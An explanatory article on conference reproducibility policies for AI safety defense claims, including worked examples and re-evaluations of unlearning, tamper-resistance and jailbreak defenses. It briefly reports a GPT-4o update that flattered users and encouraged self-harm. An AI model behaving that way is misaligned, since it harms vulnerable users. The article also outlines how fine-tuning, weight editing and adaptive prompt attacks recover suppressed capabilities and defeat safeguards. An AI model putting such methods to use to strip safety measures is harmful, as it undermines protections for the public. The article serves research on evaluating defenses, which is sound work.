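# Conference artifact and reproducibility policies applied to AI safety defense claims

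## Defense claims, checkpoints and conference review

Artifact and reproducibility policies are a conference's rules on what researchers must supply with a paper so that others can check it. An artifact is anything beyond the paper's text that its results depend on, such as code, data, logs or a trained model. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the largest machine learning conferences, both publish work on AI safety.

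Some AI safety papers rest on a defense claim, which says that a method makes a model resist a stated class of attacks or removes a capability so that nobody can easily recover it. A reader can follow the reasoning from the paper alone, but checking whether the defense holds usually means attacking the model, which the reader can do thoroughly only with a copy of it.

### Checkpoints and queries

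A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. A checkpoint with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. Anyone who has the checkpoint can run the model on their own hardware, inspect its internal computations, and train it further (fine-tuning).

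Most users never have access to a model's checkpoint. They type into a website or use software that sends text to a company's interface, and they get text back. Casper, Kolt and colleagues call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With queries alone, a tester can run a set of questions, write attacks by hand, or try an attack that worked on another model. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), the gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune. Casper, Kolt and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which testers can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights.

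Definitions of white-box access vary slightly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and the training pipeline, while the 2024 paper labels them separately as "outside-the-box". Under the 2026 definition, a checkpoint released without its training data gives less than white-box access.

Releasing a checkpoint also ends the developer's control over it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. But OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads when the paper was written, so it cannot withdraw the copies already on other people's machines.

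### Robustness, unlearning and tamper resistance

Robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behavior when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A typical robustness claim is that a chat model trained to refuse requests for help with crimes still refuses when users wrap the request in a story or add a string of characters that a search program found. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, gathered eight public models whose developers had trained them to refuse in this way. A robustness claim covers only the attacks it names. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the specific defense.

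Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows particular knowledge. For example, a model that answered most questions about dangerous virology correctly might do no better than guessing after unlearning. But a model that has lost a fact and one that has merely stopped producing it can give identical answers to every question on a test.

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive further training or editing of the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also count changes to a model's internal representations as tampering in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing tamper resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of a tamper-resistance claim in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on dual-use biology from the training data, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and reported that the models resisted up to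 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. (A step is one update of the weights; a token is a word or piece of a word.) They also released the models, so others can test the result.

The claim a developer needs depends on how people will access the model. Robustness to hostile prompts may be enough if people can use the model only through an interface and the company controls all training. Once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model, and an unlearning result that doesn't cover further training doesn't show whether the unlearning would survive such an attack.

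### What "reproducible" can mean

The word covers at least three different achievements, and a defense paper can manage one of them without the others.

In the narrowest sense, reproducing a result means rerunning the authors' code on their data and getting the same numbers. A rerun catches a mistyped table, a missing file or a score that came from the wrong version of the model. It cannot show that the authors chose a good test, because an attack that failed because it was weak will fail again in the rerun.

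A rebuild is more demanding, because another team must write its own code from the paper's description, train its own model, and get similar numbers. The numbers will rarely be identical, since training involves chance. A successful rebuild shows that the result did not depend on one lucky run or on a detail missing from the paper. When a rebuild fails, the reason is often unclear, because the original authors can reply that the other team built the defense badly. Hossain and colleagues' toolkit includes their own re-implementations of seven defenses, but to compare five defended versions of one Llama model, they used the weights that the original authors had released.

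In the widest sense, a result is reproducible if its conclusion survives tests the authors did not run. This is a bonus for many machine-learning papers, but it is nearly all of what a defense claim means, since real attackers choose their own attacks. Che and colleagues point out that trying inputs can only put a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, because there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe and a tester has tried a few thousand at best. Hossain and colleagues describe research on tamper resistance as suffering "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because papers differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

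In 2026, NeurIPS introduced a track for such checking, which happens after the original paper is published. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of the "reproducibility, replicability, and generalizability of published claims", terms that roughly correspond to rerunning, rebuilding and testing further. The track takes studies that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted, and it welcomes failed reproductions as well as confirmations.

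### How a paper passes through review

A paper enters review as an anonymous PDF. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September. The handbook from NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, followed by references, appendices and the paper checklist, a set of questions on reproducibility and ethics that authors must answer in the PDF. ICML has similar rules but allows eight pages. At NeurIPS, code and data go in a separate ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes. A 16-gigabyte checkpoint is about 160 times that limit, so authors who want reviewers to have one must host it elsewhere and link to it anonymously.

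The paper then goes to reviewers, who are other researchers in the field. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. ICML aims for three reviews per paper. Reviewers are unpaid, and ICML's reciprocal reviewing system requires some submitting authors to review. A NeurIPS reviewer grades a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6. Reviewers at both conferences can choose whether to open the supplementary files.

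An area chair is a more senior volunteer who oversees a batch of papers, chases late reviews, leads the discussion, and writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. One area chair, leimao (2026), handled 16 papers on top of a job and "found it hard" (*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*). NeurIPS now tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area, according to its *Refining the Review Cycle*. This ought to help with defense papers, where knowing the usual attacks matters.

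Authors see the reviews and reply in writing, but neither conference lets them upload a revised paper at this stage. At NeurIPS, they may report new results in the reply, but the recommendation is still based on the original submission. NeurIPS also lets them send a link to code only if reviewers asked for it. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs, then try to keep standards consistent across the subject. Program chairs run the process and settle difficult cases.

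A reviewer or area chair who sees a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics can flag the paper for ethics review, and the form includes a box for "safety and security". Under the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, each one reviews up to five papers, comments on risks and harms, and recommends ways to reduce them. Ethics reviewers advise but do not vote on acceptance. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit.

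If the conference accepts the paper, the authors add their names, use one additional page to answer criticisms, and upload the final, or "camera-ready", version. Both conferences publish an accepted paper's reviews alongside it. Nobody has to run or attack the model at any stage.

### Who relies on acceptance

The main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The fact sheet from ICML (2026) lists 6,552 acceptances from 24,661 submissions, about 27%. Because both conferences turned away about three in four papers, readers outside the field have some reason to treat acceptance as a mark of quality.

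For defense claims, those readers include developers and officials with decisions to make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, urges developers who publish their weights to build safeguards into the models themselves. It identifies unlearning as "an important frontier" but concedes that the methods are at an early stage. A developer who takes that advice will look for an unlearning method in the research literature. If the method works less well than reported, the developer may find out only after publishing weights that nobody can recall. Officials who write rules for open models have a similar problem, and most of them cannot run the attacks themselves. For such readers, peer review may be the only independent check available.

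A literature survey by Casper and O'Brien's group found that researchers often report that their own defenses resist thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while second parties who attack the same kinds of defense tend to break them within a few hundred steps.

### An 8-billion-parameter example

The following NeurIPS submission is imaginary, but its numbers come from a real experiment by Che and colleagues.

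The team chooses Llama-3-8B-Instruct as its base model, the model to which it will apply the defense. Meta has published this model, and anyone can download it. It has about 8 billion parameters, or weights. The team assembles 1,600 passages from biology papers for the model to forget and up to 1,600 passages of ordinary encyclopedia text for it to retain.

Che and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods, and representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, did best on their combined measure. It trains small add-on components at several layers of the network to keep the model's activations the same on passages to retain, and to point them in a direction unrelated to the original one on passages to forget. This is meant to scramble whatever the model previously computed about the topic.

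The team measures the result with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper. Each question offers four answers, so guessing earns about 25%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states the usual reading of the scores, that lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting. O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as a proxy, covering knowledge that is related to biological threats but safe to publish.

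| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous-biology proxy; chance is 0.25) | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| AGIEval (further multiple-choice questions) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MT-Bench, divided by ten (long written answers) | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The general tests are there because wrecking a model is an easy way to make it forget. Another method in the same experiment, gradient difference, brought WMDP-Bio down to exactly 0.25, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.13 and it could hardly write a fluent answer. Che and colleagues therefore combine the two effects:

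unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general utility) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − chance)

General utility is a weighted average of MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench (50%). The overall score ranges from 0 for the unmodified base model to 1 for a perfect result. Representation rerouting lowers WMDP-Bio by 0.44 and utility by about 0.01. The largest possible drop in WMDP-Bio is 0.45, so the method scores (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. Gradient difference scores 0.17.

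Based on the 0.96, the imaginary team writes that the hazardous knowledge is gone. Its table shows only that the model does about as well as someone guessing when asked these questions in this format. It doesn't show whether the knowledge has been removed from the weights or is still there but undetected by the test.

The team's training code would fit in the ZIP file. The passages it trained the model to forget come from a collection that the benchmark's creators share only with researchers who register for it. The team must decide whether to release the 16-gigabyte checkpoint of the unlearned model. The base model, which scores 0.70, is already public.

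## What a released checkpoint lets outsiders test

The hypothetical team wrote that the hazardous knowledge is gone, but did not say what an attacker may do to recover it. An attacker could reword a question, train the model on 50 biology papers, or train it on 50,000, each harder to withstand than the last. Until the team specifies which of these attacks the model should withstand, no experiment can disprove the claim.

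### What a defense claim asserts

A complete defense claim names a class of attacks A, a budget B and a threshold τ (tau). The budget limits what the attacker may spend, for example 1,000 queries or 500 steps of fine-tuning. The claim is then:

for every attack a in A that costs at most B, S(a, M) ≤ τ

S(a, M) is the success rate of attack a against the defended model M. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a sample claim from image recognition, where attackers alter pictures slightly to fool a classifier. The claim is that the classifier keeps 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the model and may change each pixel value by at most 0.031.

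Nobody can try every attack in A. Authors choose a smaller set T, run those attacks, and report the highest success rate they see. Since T is only a part of A:

highest S(a, M) over T ≤ highest S(a, M) over A

The reported figure is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. Image researchers usually report accuracy under attack instead, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on that accuracy. Computing the exact value is generally intractable. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on accuracy, but the paper notes that such bounds often underestimate robustness significantly.

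One successful attack of the kind a defense claims to withstand refutes the claim, but a failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attack was strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness "a negative goal" for this reason, and tells authors to try as hard as they can to break their own defense. Careful authors limit their conclusions to the attacks they tested. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them, and describes it as the first method robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

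### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a paper says that no prompt attack using up to 1,000 queries per request can make its model comply with more than 10 of 100 harmful requests. The authors try three attacks, each using 300 queries per request. The attacks succeed on 3, 6 and 8 requests, so the paper reports a worst case of 8%.

A reviewer reruns the code and again gets 3, 6 and 8 for the three attacks. Then an outsider tries a fourth attack, also with 300 queries per request, and it succeeds on 41 requests. The worst-case success rate was therefore at least 41%, and the claim was already false when the reviewer confirmed the table.

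The paper's three attacks might even have been enough to refute the claim. If no two of them succeed on the same request, an attacker who runs all three uses 900 queries per request, which is within the budget, and gets 17 answers. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to find the best attack for each example before averaging, which would have shown this.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made small, harmless changes to popular unlearning benchmarks and found cases where supposedly unlearned information was still accessible. They also warn that methods can overfit to the test questions.

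A single named fine-tuning attack covers many variants, because the attacker chooses the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the data and much else. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack, or about 7,500 attempts across 21 models and nine attacks. Nobody can run a search like this without the weights. The researchers reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

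### What each level of access allows

The table below builds on the classification by Casper and colleagues, with rows added for what a conference paper might release.

| What outsiders have | What they can test | What they still cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The reasoning, the arithmetic, and whether the attacks tried match the claim | Anything about the model's behavior |
| Code only | Whether the recipe runs; any attack on a model they rebuild | The model that produced the reported results |
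| Query interface | New questions, handwritten attacks, attacks that worked on other models, automated searches that need only outputs | Gradient-based attacks, recovery by fine-tuning, internal activity |
| Gated weights | All of the query tests, plus gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and inspection of internal activity | Nothing further on this model, but only approved people can run the tests |
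| Public weights | The same tests, by anyone | How the model changed in training; how much the defense added |
| Public weights, intermediate checkpoints and the undefended base | Also the defense's own contribution and its course during training | Other training seeds, other base models, unreported runs, a deployed system's other safeguards |

A gradient-based attack calculates which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly toward a forbidden answer. An attacker who can only query the model has to find those changes by trial and error. Inspecting the model's internal activity can show whether it still represents the right answer somewhere in its layers when it answers a question wrongly.

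Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can test a model but not copy it. This arrangement permits the same tests as gated weights, but testers depend on the host to keep the service running.

Fine-tuning can show that unlearning failed only if there is a comparison model. Any capable model will learn some virology if fine-tuned on it, so a rising score might reflect new learning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) addresses this with a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors who don't appear in models' earlier training data. Researchers can train one model on all the facts and then make it unlearn some, and train a second model on only the rest. If the first model relearns the removed facts faster than the second model learns them, it had probably retained something. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible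 for real biology, because nearly every large model has been trained on text about it.

Dorna and colleagues' tests also include quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization adds no knowledge to the model, so an "unlearned" fact that reappears afterwards must already have been in the model.

The undefended base shows whether an attack works at all and how much of a good result is due to the defense. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to attack a similar model without the defense, because an attack that fails there too may contain a bug. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that, without any attack, an ordinary Llama model complied with 13% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 5% for the same model with TAR and 2% with another safeguard called SEAM. Most of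 the refusals came from the training that Meta had already given the model. The central question of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) is how much credit an evaluation may give a defense for refusals that would have happened anyway.

A rough match for the base model is a poor substitute for the exact one. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust image classifiers with undefended ones to measure how much the defenses reduce ordinary accuracy. When a robust model has a modified architecture, it is compared with the closest standard model, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the architecture rather than the defense. The imaginary team can avoid this problem by naming the exact version of Llama it started from, which is already public. A team that trained its own base model would have to release that model too.

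Intermediate checkpoints let outsiders see how a defense developed during training, including whether its best score was stable or a fluke at one checkpoint. Che and colleagues released eight evenly spaced checkpoints for each of their eight unlearning methods, 64 models in all.

### The attribution problem

Suppose the imaginary team releases its code but no weights. An outsider retrains the model, attacks it, and recovers most of the biology knowledge. The team can reply that the outsider chose a bad learning rate, stopped training too early or used different passages. Using different passages is quite likely, because only registered researchers can obtain the ones the model is meant to forget. The reply may be honest and even correct, but nobody can check it without the original weights.

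Re-evaluators acknowledge that the version they attack may differ from the original defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published defenses for image classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can break them. They caution that a successful attack on one of these is not "a definitive break" of the defense, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Kuo and colleagues trained both of the safeguards they attacked, and trained SEAM on the dataset used for TAR to keep the comparison consistent. That choice is sensible, but it lets SEAM's developers object that the attacked model differs from theirs.

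A failed attack on a rebuilt model is also inconclusive, because the outsider may have built a stronger defense than the published one or damaged the model so badly that it cannot answer anything.

Testing the original checkpoint avoids these arguments, because the outsider attacks the same model the paper describes. Che and colleagues trained their own TAR model and also tested the one TAR's authors released publicly.

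Authors can still reply that an attack was outside the class they claimed to resist. Carlini and colleagues accept this reply, arguing that an attack that exceeds the stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defense. Whether the reply is valid in a given case depends on how precisely the paper stated those limits. For this reason, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, urge authors to confine their claims to narrow, well-defined threats.

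### What a checkpoint leaves open

A checkpoint comes from one training run on one base model, so outsiders who attack it test only that model. The method might do better or worse with another base model or in another run. Even the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of a run, can matter a great deal. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) report that their defense withstood three passes through the attacker's data at a certain learning rate with a seed of 17, but failed after one pass at the same rate with a seed of 7. They used a standard seed of 42 for their main results and gave no average over seeds.

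Outsiders with the weights can at least repeat an attack with different random seeds. Qi and colleagues did this for two defenses, and according to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), it was enough to overturn some of the original conclusions. To vary the seed used to train the defense, outsiders would have to retrain it from code.

A checkpoint also doesn't show how many others the authors discarded. For example, if a worthless defense has a 5% chance of passing the authors' test by luck, a team that trains 20 versions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one that passes. If the team releases that one, outsiders who repeat the test will see it pass. They have a better chance of exposing it with an attack that wasn't used in the selection, but only a record of all 20 runs would show how the checkpoint was selected.

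A company that runs a commercial chatbot may also filter what users type, screen the model's answers and suspend accounts. An attack that breaks the model on its own might not get past these safeguards, and the product may be badly designed even if the model resists attack.

### What guidelines and leaderboards ask for

The advice to release models predates the current language model defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2018 that publishing source code and a trained model, along with a specific claim, was "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims". At the time, four of the defenses they studied had complete code available.

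A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned the advice into a checklist. They listed "Release pre-trained models and source code" among the items that can invalidate a robustness claim if neglected. They said the released model should be the one evaluated in the paper, since releasing a different one makes comparison with the paper much less useful. They considered models as important as code, especially when some researchers could not afford the training. They also asked for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a single input, because authors tend to write code that processes thousands of inputs quickly, and a newcomer first needs something simple that works. They warned against following the list mechanically and said that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item.

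RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers run by Croce and colleagues, requires a public paper and a released checkpoint for each entry. The organizers rerun a standard set of four attacks themselves. Authors can enter temporarily without a checkpoint if they run the attacks, but the organizers mark the result "unverified" and may remove it if the checkpoint never arrives. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit it, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy. One model's accuracy under attack fell from 52.4% in the original paper to 18.5% in the standard test, and to 7.4% after the organizers adapted an attack.

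A checkpoint can be tested without being made public. Croce and colleagues also accept private submissions, in which authors email the model to the organizers, who list the result but do not share the file. This would let organizers check a hazardous model without publishing it, but they would have to store it safely, and outsiders would have to trust the organizers' test and could not try their own attacks. RobustBench has had an easier task than a language model conference would, because its entries classify pictures and pose little danger if they leak. It also rejects several types of defense that its standard attacks cannot measure reliably, such as randomized classifiers.

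Unlearning benchmarks have weaker rules. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 checkpoints, including 60 trained to check the measures of forgetting. Of these, 30 were trained on the target facts and 30 were not, so a good measure should distinguish the two groups. For new methods, OpenUnlearning asks contributors for the exact command that reproduces their results and encourages them to upload the unlearned model. eval-learn, a toolkit for unlearning in image generators, asks contributors to make sure their code fits its framework and passes its tests before they submit it. Such tests can catch software faults but cannot establish that the model has forgotten anything.

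### Whether code is enough

Code is smaller than a checkpoint and less risky to release than a dangerous model, and it lets readers try the method with new seeds and on other base models. Carlini and colleagues call code "the definitive reference for the algorithm" because a short paper leaves details out. If a paper claims that a method works in general, a checkpoint alone is weaker evidence than code.

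But code helps only people who can get it to run and can afford the compute. Carlini, Rando and colleagues could not get most of the published defenses they examined to run within a few hours. Training can also take a lot of compute. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR for 750 rounds, each simulating 4 to 16 steps of an attack. Rebuilding one of O'Brien and colleagues' models is an extreme case, because it requires training a language model from scratch. Coding agents may make old software easier to run, but when a rebuilt defense fails, it can still be unclear whether the original method or the rebuild was at fault.

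When a method takes little compute, like the imaginary team's training on a few thousand passages, releasing the code with exact settings, the data and results from several seeds is almost enough. An outsider can train the model many times, and if every version breaks, it becomes hard to believe that a faulty rebuild is to blame. The case for releasing a checkpoint is strongest when training takes a lot of compute, the data are restricted, or results vary a lot between runs.

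### Whether a query interface is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. If a paper claims only that a particular chatbot, with all its filters, resists attacks by people who type into it, then the chatbot is the right thing to test, and testing its weights alone would be incomplete.

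Even then, the interface is a poor long-term record because the company can change the model at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and a later tester may be attacking a different model. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to leading companies' systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries. A conference would need the company to keep an unchanged version available and allow attacks on it.

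Access to weights can also help outsiders predict how well hostile prompts will work. Che and colleagues compared attacks that alter a model's weights or internal activity with attacks that use only prompts. Models vulnerable to one kind tended to be vulnerable to the other, and brief fine-tuning usually recovered more suppressed capability than the best prompt attack. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate conservatively what undiscovered prompts might achieve. The evidence is limited because the researchers used known prompt attacks to stand in for future ones and tested unlearning only on versions of one Llama model.

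Claims of unlearning and tamper resistance are harder to test through queries alone, because testers cannot fine-tune the model to try to recover suppressed knowledge.

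## What re-evaluations of published defenses found

Researchers have been re-testing published defenses for about ten years. Some attacked the checkpoint the original authors had released, and others had to rebuild the model from code or from the paper. Most of the defenses did far worse than their papers had reported. A bad result counts more against the original paper if the re-test used the same model and only the attacks that the defense was claimed to resist.

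### Image classifiers

The early re-tests dealt with image recognition. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered pictures. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradients that standard attacks follow, which the researchers called "obfuscated gradients". Standard attacks failed against these defenses even though the classifiers were still vulnerable. The researchers got past all seven, at least in part.

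Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2020 and broke every one with attacks tailored to each defense. By early 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as "a persistent cycle" of new defenses and adaptive attacks that break them.

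Tramèr and colleagues also valued a defense's code more than the paper's description of it. The models were small by today's standards, so rebuilding one took far fewer resources than rebuilding a defended language model.

### Unlearning

The imaginary team's unlearned model, which scored 0.26 on WMDP-Bio, is based on a real one that Che and colleagues trained and attacked. Their best prompt attack raised the score to only 0.28. Their best tampering attack, which could change the model's weights or internal activations, raised it to 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the original Llama model.

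The other methods they tried mostly went the same way. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy, where chance is 0.25.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best of five prompt attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
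| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Pullback and project | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning. TAR had the lowest score after attack, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluent text.

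Che and colleagues trained all of these models themselves, except for one public TAR model, so a method's developers could blame its failure on the retraining. That objection would be awkward for RepNoise, because Domenic Rosati, lead author of the RepNoise paper, also co-authored the study that broke it. For RMU, a separate test used the developers' own checkpoint.

Li and colleagues published the unlearning method RMU along with the WMDP benchmark. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) downloaded the public RMU checkpoint, built on Zephyr-7B. The base model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and the unlearned version 29.9%. They fine-tuned the unlearned version on ten passages from the collection it was supposed to retain, which by design does not overlap with the hazardous material. Its score rose to 61.6%, while its general knowledge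 score fell by less than two points. Another attack, which changed the model's internal activations but not its weights, raised the WMDP-Bio score to 64.7%. Ten passages of unrelated text cannot teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

RMU's developers have a fair answer to part of this. They had assumed an attacker who could only send queries, and they reported that fine-tuning on the hazardous passages reversed the unlearning. But they also reported that GCG, an automated prompt search, failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to the method and recovered 53.9%. This result is harder to dismiss as out of scope because the developers had cited GCG's failure as evidence of robustness.

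The re-evaluators trained two more models themselves, one with the unlearning method NPO and one with DPO, a standard way of training models to refuse. With ten unrelated passages, these models reached 52.7% and 57.0%, respectively. Nobody had yet examined how well NPO removes hazardous knowledge, so the NPO result doesn't refute any paper.

The two studies of RMU agree reasonably well. Scores rose from about 30% to above 60% on the developers' checkpoint and from 26% to 57% on the rebuilt one. For this method, at least, the rebuild led to the right conclusion, but confirming that required the original checkpoint.

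### TAR, RepNoise and a dispute

Qi and colleagues had nearly everything an outsider could want to re-evaluate RepNoise and TAR, including the original checkpoints, code, data and attack settings for both.

RepNoise's code presented the attacker's training data in a fixed order by default. Qi and colleagues reproduced the RepNoise paper's numbers with that setting, then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the ordinary Llama model.

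They found the same weakness in TAR. The original paper reported near-chance WMDP-Bio accuracy after two fine-tuning attacks and about 45% after a third. These figures fell within the range of the five new runs, but the highest accuracy under each attack exceeded 60%, not far below that of the undefended model. A reviewer who ran each paper's code only once could easily have reproduced the reported results of both.

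Small changes to the attacks made them more reliable. Fine-tuning recovered the knowledge more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original authors' custom training software with a widely used package. Fine-tuning on harmless text also recovered it, as in the RMU study. For RepNoise, 100 ordinary questions and answers were enough to restore much of the harmful behavior.

TAR's own paper reported that one kind of fine-tuning largely broke the defense, but according to Qi and colleagues, it did not emphasize this in its claims. The paper also averaged results over 28 attacks, which makes the model look safer than it is because an attacker needs only the most effective one.

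The first public TAR checkpoint scored about 25% on the standard test, in which the model picks one of four letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

TAR's developers responded in an appendix to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They had found that the supposedly harmless text in their training data contained a significant amount of the material the model was meant to forget, and they blamed this for the chat-format weakness. They cleaned the data and trained new models. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues tested a second version of the checkpoint and confirmed that the weakness was gone, although the new model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

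The developers also explained why their own repeated tests had missed the variation. A software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the data orders used in testing had already appeared in training. After fixing this, they also saw results vary at 1,000 steps. They maintain that TAR consistently resists attacks for 500 steps, and they now average each attack over three seeds.

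Of these defense teams, TAR's developers came closest to winning a dispute. They fixed one fault and kept part of their claim, but they now defend it for only 500 steps, while Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as covering up to 5,000. The outside attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so their final scores do not directly test the 500-step claim. Because both sides used the same checkpoints and code, they could trace the disagreement to particular faults instead of arguing about whether someone had implemented TAR badly.

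Kuo and colleagues later rebuilt the TAR and SEAM defenses and attacked them without any fine-tuning. Their main attack edits the weights to remove refusals. It raised SEAM's compliance with harmful requests from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three sets of requests. TAR held up better, with compliance reaching 26% on one set and 62% on another.

Results on the third set, HarmBench, are harder to interpret. Before any attack, the rebuilt TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the model without a defense. TAR's developers could reasonably take that as a sign that the rebuild was faulty. The paper also gives two figures for what it describes as the same search against TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another. Anyone with the rebuilt checkpoint could check which is right.

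TAR and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning, so their developers can also say that this attack falls outside their claims. Kuo and colleagues answer that anyone with the weights can use it and would probably try it first because it takes few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests three open-weight models including one with a self-destructing safeguard, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is too narrow a standard. The developers' original claims may still hold, but a company that has published its weights remains exposed to the attack.

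Using the original authors' weights, Hossain and colleagues found that defenses added after the main training run largely failed. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) reviews work on tamper resistance and concludes that existing defenses weaken when testers vary the attack.

### Defenses against hostile prompts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email or web page the model reads while working for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated search not designed for the defense.

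| Defense | Approach | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% attack success |
| RPO | Add an optimized protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model to disrupt harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
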